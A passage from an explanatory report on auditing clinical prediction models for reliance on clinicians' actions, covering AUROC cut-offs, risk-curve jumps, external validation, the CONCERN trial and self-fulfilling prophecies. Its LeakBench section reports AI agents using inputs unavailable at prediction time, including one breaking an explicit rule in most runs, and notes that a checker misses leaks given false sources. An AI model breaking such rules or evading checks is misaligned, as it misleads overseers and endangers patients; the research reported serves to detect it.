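A lower AUROC before the proxy shows that the model is less accurate at that stage, which may be all a hospital needs to know before buying it. The size of the drop in AUROC doesn't measure how much the model relied on expert judgement, because the cut-off changes several other things.

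Counting only the scores a model produced before a doctor placed an order changes the group of patients being tested. It excludes anyone whose doctor placed an order before the model's first score, and these may be the most obvious cases. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before lactate orders, one measure of accuracy fell and another rose, a sign that the mix of patients had changed.

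The cut-off also leaves only predictions made further ahead of the event. If a doctor orders a culture six hours before a patient meets the sepsis criteria, the cut-off removes every score from those last six hours, when the patient's measurements were probably getting worse. The remaining predictions are harder even for a model that ignores orders, and they rely on less data because fewer test results have come back.

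The number of scores per patient can lower the AUROC too. Many evaluations use each patient's highest score, and a patient with more scores has more chances of a high one. Suppose a worthless model gives every patient random scores. If a septic patient has m scores and another patient has n, the probability that the septic patient has the highest score is

m / (m + n).

If a model scores patients at random and each patient's highest score is used, the AUROC is 0.5 when every patient has ten scores. If the cut-off leaves the septic patients with five scores while the others still have ten, the AUROC falls to 5/15, or 0.33, even though the model had no information to lose.

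Real scores change slowly, so the effect is smaller than this, but the imbalance can be large. In Kamran and colleagues' data, septic patients met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours. That may help explain why the AUROC before the first order was slightly below 0.5. Tuttle and colleagues' patient-level analysis also used unequal periods. It took the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for septic patients and from the whole stay for everyone else. To avoid this, auditors can compare patients at the same hour of their stay, using the same number of scores for each.

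A physiology-only comparison model helps with the remaining changes. Auditors train it without orders or treatments, then apply the same cut-offs to both models. Changes in patients, timing and data should affect both, so the extra fall in the audited model is a rough estimate of how much it relied on actions:

extra fall = (fall in the audited model) − (fall in the comparison model).

In Kamran and colleagues' study, the difference was 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06. The subtraction assumes that the other changes affect both models equally, and it is unreliable when a model's accuracy is near chance. Their comparison model fell to 0.51, so it had little accuracy left to lose. A better one might have fallen further, in which case the estimate of 0.06 would be too high.

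### Patients whom nobody had acted on

In step 6, auditors divide patients by whether staff took the action before the prediction. As with the chest tubes, they should do this for patients with and without the outcome, then compare across the groups. For sepsis, the most useful comparison is between septic patients without a culture order and non-septic patients with one, because relying on the order would give the wrong answer for both.

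*Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* applies a version of this test to septic patients in emergency departments. The researchers divided the patients by whether staff had ordered a blood culture or a nurse-led sepsis screening set within 30 minutes of triage, the first assessment on arrival. Staff are more likely to learn something new from a correct alert for a patient with neither order.

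There may be very few patients without an order. Of the 3,766 septic patients in Kamran and colleagues' study, only 228 never had an order for antibiotics, fluids, lactate or a culture. Patients without an order may also have milder or less typical disease, so a lower AUROC among them could mean that their outcomes are harder to predict. Auditors can test the physiology-only model on the same groups to see whether its AUROC falls as much.

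### Jumps and dips in risk curves

Steps 3 to 6 mostly test for actions that mark patients as high-risk. Step 7 tests for the opposite effect, in which treatment makes dangerous conditions look safe, as may have happened with asthma in the pneumonia data.

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number. Suppose the untreated risk of death rises steadily with creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, and a treatment halves the risk. The recorded risk depends on who gets the treatment:

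| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Untreated risk | Recorded risk if doctors treat everyone from 4 upwards | Recorded risk if they treat 0%, 40%, 80% and 100% of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 12% |
| 5 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

If doctors treat only patients above a strict threshold, the recorded risk drops from 15% to 10% as patients get sicker, which should make an auditor suspicious. If doctors instead treat a larger share of patients as the danger increases, the risk curve looks smooth, even though treatment has halved the risk of the sickest patients. A smooth curve is therefore no evidence that a model predicts untreated risk.

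*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such patterns automatically. The study used the pneumonia data from 78 hospitals and three versions of MIMIC. The MIMIC versions contained 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays and together cover about three decades of intensive care at one Boston hospital.

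The researchers fitted additive models like the one Caruana and colleagues had used for pneumonia. The decision trees behind the curves can represent sudden jumps that smoother methods blur. They then tested each possible jump by replacing that part of the curve with a straight line and calculating

T = log P(Y | X, curve with the jump) − log P(Y | X, curve with the straight line).

Y stands for the patients' outcomes and X for their recorded data. A large positive T means a jump fits the outcomes better than a gradual change does. The researchers also tested for places where the risk rises and then falls as a measurement increases. They ignored curves that fall and then rise, because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle. They repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples to see which patterns were stable.

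In the pneumonia data, the risk of death jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. The risk also rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen went from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then levelled off. Patients with creatinine above 5 mg/dL appeared to have a lower risk, although such high values indicate severe kidney trouble. After adjustment for the other inputs, the odds of death were 20% lower with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain.

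In later versions of the intensive care data, the sharp rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen shrank, and the jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, though the jump at 80 remained. The curve for blood sodium had a dip in every version. Risk rose as sodium climbed above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L but fell again after 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than those at 145. In the newest data, patients above 150 also received more water and electrolyte replacement.

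For creatinine, the reversal became stronger. In the newest data, risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and then fell sharply. Use of continuous dialysis rose abruptly at 3 and 6 mg/dL, so Lengerich and colleagues suggested that patients with lower creatinine might benefit from more of it.

The curves are not enough to support that suggestion. Some people with very high creatinine have long-standing kidney failure and regular dialysis, while a moderate rise can accompany a sudden, life-threatening illness. The recorded risk could therefore fall at high values because the patients are different, even if dialysis in intensive care had no effect. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that establishing cause would require prospective studies, and that some apparent jumps may reflect sparse data.

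A treatment explanation is more convincing when treatment records change at the same point as the risk. *Neural Additive Models* (2020), which fits each curve with a small neural network, found jumps at systolic pressures of 175, 200 and 225 in an older version of the intensive care data. It attributes them to treatments that doctors probably start at those levels, but this is an inference from the shape of the curve. Auditors should also check how the database codes its values, because coding alone produced the strange heart-rate curve in the pneumonia data.

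If the audited model isn't additive, auditors can fit an additive model to the same records. Its curves show patterns in the records, and auditors can check whether the audited model's scores follow them.

### A hospital with different habits

In step 8, auditors test the unchanged model at a hospital where staff order tests differently. If doctors at the original hospital decide which patients with a fever get a culture, a good choice would be a hospital that takes one from every such patient. A culture order there would be much weaker evidence that a doctor was concerned, so a model that relied on those orders should do worse.

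Lasko and colleagues trace the problem of models performing poorly at new hospitals back to 1961, when Homer Warner introduced the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, and the model then failed on outside data. They write that adding a second hospital's records to the training data often restores accuracy there, but that performance at a third can still be close to random.

A drop in accuracy can have causes other than judgement. The second hospital may have different patients, define the outcome differently or use different codes for the same laboratory test. Lasko and colleagues partly attribute the poor result in the first outside test of Epic's sepsis model to a more careful definition of sepsis. Auditors should therefore align the codes and definitions first, then also test the physiology-only model at both hospitals. They should also compare how often each kind of order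 is followed by the outcome, because two hospitals can order the same number of cultures for different reasons.

Wong and colleagues' study of four health systems is only a partial test of this kind, because each system had retrained the model locally. Even with retraining, the systems needed very different alert thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases, so one hospital can't safely copy another's threshold.

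With records from several hospitals, researchers can train a model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. This favours patterns that hold at every hospital, but a model can still pass by relying on habits that all the hospitals share. For example, US hospitals follow the same national quality rules for sepsis and may order similar tests in response.

A later period at the same hospital can serve as a second site if staff have changed their routines. Auditors need real dates for this comparison, because they can't tell from shifted dates which patients came before a new protocol.

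### Could the model have noticed first?

A model can do well in all eight steps without detecting a decline before the staff do. Vendors often make the stronger claim that their models detect declines first, and Yang and colleagues propose three tests for it. The tests require an independent judgement of when the decline became recognisable, because neither the final outcome nor the first order shows this.

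Their notation describes one patient over time:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F_t | Everything available in the record by time t |
| T* | The first time the record was sufficient to recognise a departure from the expected course |
| Z_t | 1 if T* has passed by time t, otherwise 0 |
| p_t | The model's estimate of the probability that Z_t is 1 |
| t_AI | The first time p_t reaches the alert threshold |
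| t_r | The time of the recognition proxy |

In the first test, clinicians review a patient's record as it stood at several times and judge whether the patient had departed from the expected course at each one. Yang and colleagues give the example of a patient three days after pancreaticoduodenectomy, a major operation on the pancreas. The clinicians use only the observations, drain-fluid measurements and laboratory results available by 6 am. They don't know the model's scores or what happened next, and their sample includes patients who recovered without complications.

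To keep hindsight from influencing reviewers, the organisers can reveal each record in stages and lock each answer before showing the next stage. They can also assign different time points from the same patient's stay to different reviewers. A hospital could use validated rules instead of reviewers, or limit manual review to a sample.

Because the reviews happen at intervals, they bracket T* without fixing it exactly. If t_L* is the last time the reviewers answered no and t_U* is the first time they answered yes, then

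t_L* < T* ≤ t_U*.

Here is an invented timeline for one patient:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 am | Reviewers find no departure |
| 6 am | Reviewers find no departure (t_L*) |
| 10 am | Reviewers find a departure (t_U*) |
| 11 am | The model issues its first alert (t_AI) |
| 3 pm | A doctor orders an unplanned scan (t_r) |
| 9 am next day | Staff record the complication (t_E) |

The second test measures how well p_t matches Z_t across all reviewed patients. It covers ranking, the accuracy of the probabilities, and the number of false alarms per day of patient care. A patient who departed from the expected course and then recovered still counts as positive.

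A model trained to predict complications isn't necessarily a model of the patient's current state. Suppose it correctly gives one group a 30% risk of a complication and another group 70%. If all patients who depart from the expected course have a complication, and no others do, then 30% and 70% are also the probabilities of a departure. But if 80% of patients with a departure have a complication, and so do 20% of those without one, the probabilities of a departure are about 17% and 83%. The outcome data fit both possibilities, so only the reviewers' judgements can distinguish them.

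The third test compares the time of the first alert with the bracket and the proxy. In the timeline, the alert came after the decline was recognisable and four hours before the scan order, which supports the vendor's claim. An alert at 5 am would have predicted a future decline. An alert at 8 am could have come before or after T*, and one at 4 pm would have come after the doctor had acted.

Yang and colleagues also separate this lead from the warning time that studies usually report:

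t_E − t_AI = (t_r − t_AI) + (t_E − t_r).

The alert came 22 hours before staff recorded the complication, but only 4 hours before the doctor ordered the scan. If staff had recorded the complication a day later, the reported warning time would have been 46 hours, even though the model was no better.

The result can also depend on which proxy is used. If a nurse wrote "drain fluid looks cloudy, keep an eye on it" at 10.30 am, the model's alert came half an hour after the first written concern. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the third test with earlier and later proxies. They also recommend running the model silently, because visible alerts could prompt the orders that serve as proxies.

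Yang and colleagues analysed no dataset, so it isn't known how often reviewers would agree or how much the reviews would cost. The closest evidence is Weissman and colleagues' survey about when to start antibiotics, but all its cases were sepsis, whereas Yang and colleagues' first test requires a mixture of sepsis and other cases.

Even a successful trial wouldn't show that the model predicted the problem before anyone privately suspected it. If a nurse thinks a patient looks grey but writes nothing down, her concern can't affect t_r, but it can still affect the record because she may check the patient's blood pressure more often. The reviewers and the model could then both benefit from her concern without any sign that they had.

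### When AI agents build the model

AI agents can now choose a clinical model's inputs, write the code and evaluate the results with little human involvement. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents use inputs that wouldn't be available at prediction time.

The task was to predict death in hospital, using three datasets:

| Dataset | Admissions | Deaths | Prediction time | Examples of leaking inputs |
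|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial hospital records | Generated by a program | About 8% | Admission | Later complications, procedures, length of stay |
| MIMIC-IV, one US hospital | 430,731 | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | Later laboratory results, procedures, length of stay |
| Records from 12 Chinese hospitals | 1,793,961 | 0.52% | Admission | Diagnoses not marked as present on admission, procedures, length of stay |

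An automatic checker applied six tests to each agent's model. The two critical tests required that the training and test data share no patients and that every input be available at prediction time. The other four covered the accuracy of the probabilities, results for each hospital, the handling of unfamiliar diagnosis codes, and whether using the predictions would do more good than treating everyone or no one. Bao and colleagues reported the six results separately because, in a single combined score, good results on other tests could offset leakage.

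They ran the main experiment on the artificial data, with ten runs per agent and instruction. The table shows how many runs used leaking inputs:

| Instruction | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise AUROC | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Predict at admission, using nothing later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a warning about an audit | 5 | 0 | No test | No test |
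| Revise the model after feedback from the checker | 0 | 0 | No test | No test |

The two newer models used leaking inputs every time the instructions left out the prediction time, and never when the instructions included it. In a separate chat run, Claude Fable 5.1 didn't use leaking inputs with either set of instructions. Bao and colleagues interpret the failures that occurred without a prediction time as the result of a badly specified goal. A simple program that used no language model and added whichever input most improved the AUROC also chose the leaking inputs.

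DeepSeek V3's results are more worrying because it broke an explicit rule in nine of ten runs. But these results come from August 2026 summaries without complete logs, and the newer models didn't repeat the behaviour in September.

Leakage was hard to detect from the AUROC. On MIMIC-IV, it raised the AUROC by only 0.07 but raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.38. On the artificial data, the simple program still chose every leaking input in all ten runs even when its goal was to maximize the area under the precision-recall curve.

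Bao and colleagues also gave the leaking columns misleading names, such as "severity index" for length of stay. A filter that looked for suspicious names caught the leak in all ten runs with the original names, but in none with the misleading ones. The checker still caught all ten, because it traced each input back to its source columns and rejected any new input with no stated source. It would miss a leak if an agent gave a false source. An automatic rule fixed the problem by removing the flagged inputs and retraining the model, so no agent was needed to revise the work.

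LeakBench mainly automates step 1 of the audit, and its definition of availability may be too loose. For the Chinese records, LeakBench accepts any diagnosis marked as present on admission. If coders there can add that mark after discharge, as they can in the US, some of the approved inputs also contain hindsight. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that independent clinical experts haven't yet validated the checker's rules.

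The checker also doesn't account for why an input exists. On MIMIC-IV, it accepts the earliest laboratory values from the first 24 hours, including those from tests that doctors ordered because they feared the patient would die.

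## Removing expert judgement from a model, or using it on purpose

Whether developers should remove expert judgement from a model depends on when staff will use the model. A model meant to find patients whose condition nobody suspects yet has to work without expert judgement, but removing that judgement from a model that ranks patients already under investigation would probably make it less accurate.

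### Four ways to reduce the dependence

The simplest option is to give the model only measurements that every patient on a ward gets on the same schedule. If doctors chose whom to test, this excludes the test results as well as the orders.

The loss of accuracy varies. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, measured it in 63,285 intensive care admissions at US hospitals. They predicted death or cardiac arrest from vital signs, from how often nurses recorded observations, and from both. Two studies from earlier sections allow similar comparisons:

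| Study | What the smaller model lacked | AUROC with it | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | How often staff took measurements | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Cho and colleagues | Discharge-related words in the training notes | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Wan and colleagues | How often nurses recorded observations | 0.71 | 0.67 |

In Wan and colleagues' study, the positive predictive value also fell from 26% to 12%, or from about three false alarms per correct alert to about seven. Part of this drop may instead be due to how the two models weighted their inputs. The vital-signs model was the Modified Early Warning Score, which adds up fixed points for abnormal values, whereas the combined model learned its weights from the data.

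These figures are averages over all patients, so they don't show how removing expert judgement affects a model's performance for patients nobody suspects. It may do no harm, or may even help. When Zhao and colleagues reduced a pneumothorax model's dependence on chest tubes, its AUROC rose for patients without tubes.

Developers can also end each training record at a recognition proxy, the first culture or antibiotic order, so that the model learns only from earlier data. They need to cut the records of patients without sepsis in a comparable way. Otherwise the length of a record can predict the outcome, as it did in Duke's sepsis model. Ending records early leaves less training data, because patients whose doctors order tests on arrival drop out and many others have short records. Yang and colleagues add that undocumented suspicion of sepsis can still affect the inputs before the cut. The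 updated Epic model's AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower when it was tested on data from before the first order, but this doesn't show how training on shorter records would affect a model.

Changing the label helps when the label records a decision, such as giving the first antibiotic. Developers could predict a physical event, such as a sustained fall in blood pressure, or ask clinicians to review old records and mark when treatment should have started. The clinicians in Weissman and colleagues' survey put that time an average of seven hours before the formal onset of sepsis, so such labels would give the model an earlier target, but reviewing thousands of records would be expensive. If treatment changed the outcome, as it may have for pneumonia patients with asthma, developers need causal estimation or an expert to edit the model.

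The last option is to leave the model unchanged and limit when it runs. A hospital that does this has to test the model on only the kind of patients it will run for, because an input that all those patients share can't help rank them. If the invented hospital in the first section ran its culture model only for patients with an order, the AUROC would drop from 0.85 to 0.5.

### Suspicion in the vital signs

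Restricting a model to vital signs doesn't remove all expert judgement, because nurses check patients more often when they are worried. In Wan and colleagues' data, patients who died or had a cardiac arrest had an average of 37.5 heart rate readings, compared with 24.7 for the others. They also had more blood pressure readings (35.3 against 21.6). The number of notes was the same in both groups.

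The study's design may exaggerate this difference. Wan and colleagues used data from 36 to 12 hours before death, cardiac arrest or discharge. They were therefore comparing patients close to death or cardiac arrest with patients nearly ready to leave, who usually need less monitoring.

A model can benefit from frequent checks even if nobody gives it a count of them. Suppose a model uses each patient's highest heart rate in the past day, and a stable patient has a 5% chance of a reading above 110 at each check, perhaps because she has just walked to the toilet. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one high reading is

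1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% with 4 checks, and 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% with 12.

The patient whose nurse is worried therefore tends to get a higher risk score, even if her heart is behaving exactly like everyone else's.

Developers can reduce this effect by using one reading at each of several fixed times, or data from a continuous monitor. However, *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* warns that forcing irregular records into regular intervals, as the first method does, can smooth away trends, such as a heart rate that climbs before a patient deteriorates.

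### An early warning system built on nurses' worry

The strongest case for using expert judgement on purpose comes from CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses). Researchers at Columbia University and their partners built it to detect nurses' worry from how they use patients' records. It needs no extra paperwork, unlike scores that require nurses to rate how worried they are.

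*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* lists the inputs to the second version. They include how many times nurses recorded each vital sign over the past 12 hours, whether they did so at unusual times, and how often they added a comment, but not the values of the vital signs. The model also counts the as-needed medications nurses gave and the scheduled ones they withheld, and it searches notes for topics such as chest pain or general concern.

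Comments on blood oxygen show why charting can contain information that the values lack. Nurses told the researchers that they often write these comments when they keep adjusting a patient's oxygen supply to maintain a normal reading. The reading looks fine, but the patient needs more and more help to keep it there.

In past records, a high CONCERN score was associated with 6.69 times the hazard of an event compared with a low score, after adjusting for two common vital-sign scores. The hazard is the rate at which events occur among patients who haven't yet had one. For the two vital-sign scores, the hazard at high values was only 1.74 and 1.59 times the hazard at low values. The charting patterns behind the CONCERN score therefore added information to the vital-sign scores. They might have added less to a model that used the vital signs in more detail, as in Shi and colleagues' intensive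 care study.

The researchers also report that CONCERN gave 42 hours more warning than the vital-sign scores. This means that a high CONCERN score was about as strong a sign of an event 48 hours later as a high vital-sign score was of an event 6 hours later. It doesn't show that alerts for individual patients came 42 hours earlier. It also doesn't show that CONCERN identified risk before nurses did, since the score depends on what they had already done.

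Staff initiate some of the events that CONCERN predicts, such as calls to an emergency response team and unplanned transfers to intensive care. Both its label and its inputs therefore contain staff judgement.

### The CONCERN trial

*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a year-long trial at four hospitals in two health systems, NewYork-Presbyterian and Mass General Brigham. The trial randomised whole hospital units, because staff who saw the CONCERN score for some patients might have changed how they treated others. Nurses and doctors on the intervention units saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, and could click on it to see what had raised the score and how the score had changed over 72 hours. Control units had usual care without the score.

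The developers set the thresholds so that 2% to 3% of patients would be rated red and 20% to 25% yellow. Patients had no score for their first 12 hours, and the trial excluded those in hospice or palliative care. The team also adjusted the score for demographic disparities.

*Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered 74 units, and 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with the score, compared with 0.95% on the others. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. Liu, in a summary for JournalFeed, gives the number of hospital encounters as 60,893 and reports the adjusted results for deaths and transfers:

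| Outcome | Units with the score compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (hazard ratio) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.78 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care (hazard ratio) | 1.25 | 1.09 to 1.43 |
| Length of stay (ratio, after correction) | 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

The figure for length of stay comes from *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which cites a correction that the trial's investigators published in 2026. Earlier summaries gave a reduction of 11.2%, and Columbia University Irving Medical Center announced in *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that stays were more than half a day shorter. With the corrected ratio, the six-day average stay that the trial's planners expected would be about six hours shorter. Yin and colleagues still describe a lower risk of death.

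Yin and colleagues point out that more transfers to intensive care can reflect earlier recognition and appropriate care, as well as more patients deteriorating. The lower death rate here fits the first explanation. Hospitals would still need the beds, and Liu advises them to expand intensive care before adopting such a system.

The trial is much better evidence than a high AUROC on old records because it measured what happened to patients. But it compared the whole package, including staff training and a new display, with usual care. No group received the same package with a score based on vital signs, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from nurses' charting. An independent trial elsewhere would be valuable, because a fall in deaths of more than a third is a large effect for adding an icon to a patient list, and the team that built CONCERN also ran this trial.

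Other predictive alerts haven't shown a clear benefit in trials. Yin and colleagues pooled randomised trials outside intensive care and found an odds ratio for death of 1.22 with predictive models (95% credible interval 0.61 to 2.31), a range that includes both large benefits and large harms. The pool excluded CONCERN, whose trial mixed ordinary wards with intensive care.

### Why it helps to pass on a worry

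Yang and colleagues' proof, described in the first section, applies to someone who knows both the record and the clinician's belief. But a doctor who covers several wards often doesn't know what the nurse believes. Rossetti and colleagues point out that doctors may have little time to read nurses' documentation. According to research that Wan and colleagues cite, nurses can also find it hard to justify a concern while vital signs are still normal.

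An example from the first section shows how much a doctor could gain. Staff were worried about 200 of 1,000 patients with identical measurements. Without extra care, 30% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800 would have a cardiac arrest, 100 arrests in all. Suppose the worried staff are nurses, and a charting model flags 80% of the patients they are worried about and 10% of the rest. It flags 240 patients, 52 of whom would have an arrest.

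A doctor who sees only the measurements puts every patient's risk at 10%. With the flags, she can raise that to 22% for the flagged patients and lower it to 6% for the others. If she has time to visit 240 patients and uses the flags to choose them, she will reach 52 of the 100 who would have an arrest, compared with about 24 if she chose at random. The nurse already knew which patients worried her, so the benefit comes entirely from telling someone else who can act.

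Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest other uses that don't require the model to contain information the staff lack. Administrators could use predictions based on doctors' actions to estimate how ill their current patients are as a group, and plan staffing accordingly.

### When actions and measurements disagree

Hospitals could also keep the two kinds of information apart and look for patients for whom they lead to different predictions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give the example of a CT scan for blood clots in the lungs. A model based on what the doctor does after the scan predicts low risk, but a model that analyses the image predicts high risk. Either the image model is wrong or the doctor has missed something, so someone should look again.

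Here is how this might work for 1,000 invented ward patients, 50 of whom deteriorate:

| | High risk from actions | Low risk from actions |
|---|---|---|
| High risk from measurements | 60 patients, 24 deteriorate | 80 patients, 8 deteriorate |
| Low risk from measurements | 60 patients, 9 deteriorate | 800 patients, 9 deteriorate |

An ordinary alert based on measurements would flag 140 patients, and 32 of the alerts (23%) would be correct. But staff are already acting on 24 of those 32 patients. An alert for disagreement between the measurements and the staff would flag only the 80 patients in the top right. A smaller share of its alerts would be correct (8 of 80, or 10%), but each of those 8 would concern a patient whom staff might have missed. A system like CONCERN is most useful for the patients in the bottom left, because their measurements don't yet explain the staff's concern.

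Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues proposed this comparison but didn't test it. Martin-Loeches and Cai did the same with their similar score for notes and measurements. Wan and colleagues came closer by applying both kinds of model to the same admissions. They found that combining the inputs improved accuracy, but they didn't report the outcomes of patients on whom the models disagreed.

A first test could use old records to fill in a table like the one above. Researchers would need to check why the action model gave a low risk, since the patient may, for example, have refused treatment. A trial could then test whether the alerts help.

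### How alerts change the data

Once staff act on a score, new records no longer follow the patterns in the training data. In the invented hospital, 400 of the 1,350 patients with a culture order had sepsis, or about 30%. Suppose a new alert leads doctors to order cultures for 1,000 more patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. Now about 19% of patients with an order have sepsis (450 of 2,350), but the model still predicts 30%.

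Systems based on charting have the same problem. If a hospital begins to require hourly vital signs for everyone, frequent readings no longer indicate worry. Nurses may also check a patient less often because the icon is green, and fewer entries would then help keep it green. If a red icon leads a doctor to move a patient to intensive care, that transfer counts as a correct prediction, because unplanned transfers are among the events CONCERN predicts.

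Successful alerts can make a model look worse. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without the alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 36 of the other 900 would have a cardiac arrest. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent three-quarters of the arrests among flagged patients:

| | Before staff see the alerts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 10 |
| Arrests among the other 900 | 36 | 36 |
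| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The model has helped to prevent 30 arrests, but anyone who monitors only its accuracy will think it has failed. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out that a model appears to degrade faster when the care it prompts is more effective.

Retraining on recent records could make things worse, because the new model would learn that the flagged patients have a 10% risk. If the hospital alerts staff only above 20%, the alerts for these patients would stop, and the 30 arrests would return. Lenert and colleagues recommend including the intervention in the model, so that it can separate the patient's risk from the effect of the response. The hospital would then have to record each alert and what staff did about it.

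### Predictions that come true because staff act on them

Accuracy can also stay high, or even rise, while a model harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about radiotherapy near the end of life. A hospital treats only the patients a model expects to live longest, to spare the others side effects from treatment that is unlikely to be worthwhile. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

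These invented numbers follow their example. There are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and the hospital used to treat all of them:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| Total deaths | 80 | 100 |
| AUROC for survival | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model's AUROC rises because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would conclude that the model was working better.

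In this case, checking the predicted probabilities against actual survival would reveal a problem, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30% survived. If the hospital then retrained the model, the new version would correctly predict 30%, and the same check would no longer reveal the problem.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatment, then using it has changed no group's outcomes. Either the groups received the same treatment as before or the change in treatment made no difference to them. Stable calibration, which usually reassures people, therefore means that the treatment decisions based on the model have brought no benefit.

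Whether a change in AUROC is good or bad depends on whom the hospital treats and what it did before:

| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Treatment before the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the best predicted outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
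| Patients with the best predicted outcome | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The cardiac arrest alerts belong in the first row and the radiotherapy example in the last. Hospitals can't apply the table directly to most real models, because the proof assumes a single yes-or-no input, a fixed threshold, an unchanging mix of patients and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. Simulations under these assumptions produced harmful models with a stable or rising AUROC even when treatment effects weren't extreme.

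The simulations don't show how often this happens in hospitals, but the conditions for it exist. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Also, if a group of patients received worse care in the past, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for them, and doctors may then withhold treatment because it seems futile. *Predicting neurological outcome in adult patients with cardiac arrest*, a systematic review, lists self-fulfilling prophecies as a general limitation of prognosis research.

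van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patients' outcomes as well as accuracy. A simple comparison of outcomes before and after a model arrives can mislead, because other things change at the same time. They recommend giving a random selection of caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the others, much as the CONCERN trial did with hospital units.

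After a trial ends, hospitals could keep running the model silently on a few randomly chosen units. Records from those units would show how patients do without its alerts, and developers could use them to retrain the model. But patients on those units would go without alerts that may help them.

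## Language models and generative models trained on medical records

The models in earlier sections each predict one outcome, such as sepsis or death. A generative record model instead learns to continue a patient's whole record. Developers turn the record into a sequence of coded events and train the model to predict the next event, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next piece of text. The model can then estimate the risk of many outcomes without separate training for each, which developers call zero-shot prediction.

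Most of the events in these records exist because a clinician did something or wrote something down. In the data that Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues used for Epic's model *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026), diagnoses, medications, procedures and visits make up 53% of the events, laboratory tests 34% and vital signs 13%. A model that predicts the next event therefore has to learn what clinicians will do as well as how the disease will progress.

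### One patient as a sequence

A hypothetical man arrives at an emergency department with a fever. In simplified form, his record might continue like this:

| Step | Next event | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency visit for fever | When people seek care |
| 2 | Systolic blood pressure of 90 to 100 | How illness affects blood pressure |
| 3 | Lactate sample taken | When doctors worry about sepsis |
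| 4 | Blood culture taken | When doctors worry about sepsis |
| 5 | Antibiotic ordered | When doctors start treatment |
| 6 | Lactate result: high | How ill such patients are |
| 7 | Admission to hospital | Whom doctors admit |
| 8 | Diagnosis of sepsis | When doctors record the diagnosis |

At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next event. Training reduces the total

loss = −Σ log P(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁),

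where eₜ is the event at step t. If the model gives the lactate sample a probability of 5%, that step adds 3.0 to the loss. If it has learned that doctors often take lactate from feverish patients with low blood pressure, and gives 50%, the step adds only 0.7. The formula rewards learning a doctor's habits exactly as it rewards learning the course of an infection.

To estimate a risk, the model generates many possible futures and counts how many contain the outcome. Suppose that after step 2, 20% of the man's simulated futures contain a blood culture. Sepsis follows in 40% of those futures and in 2.5% of the others. The predicted risk is then

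0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 10%.

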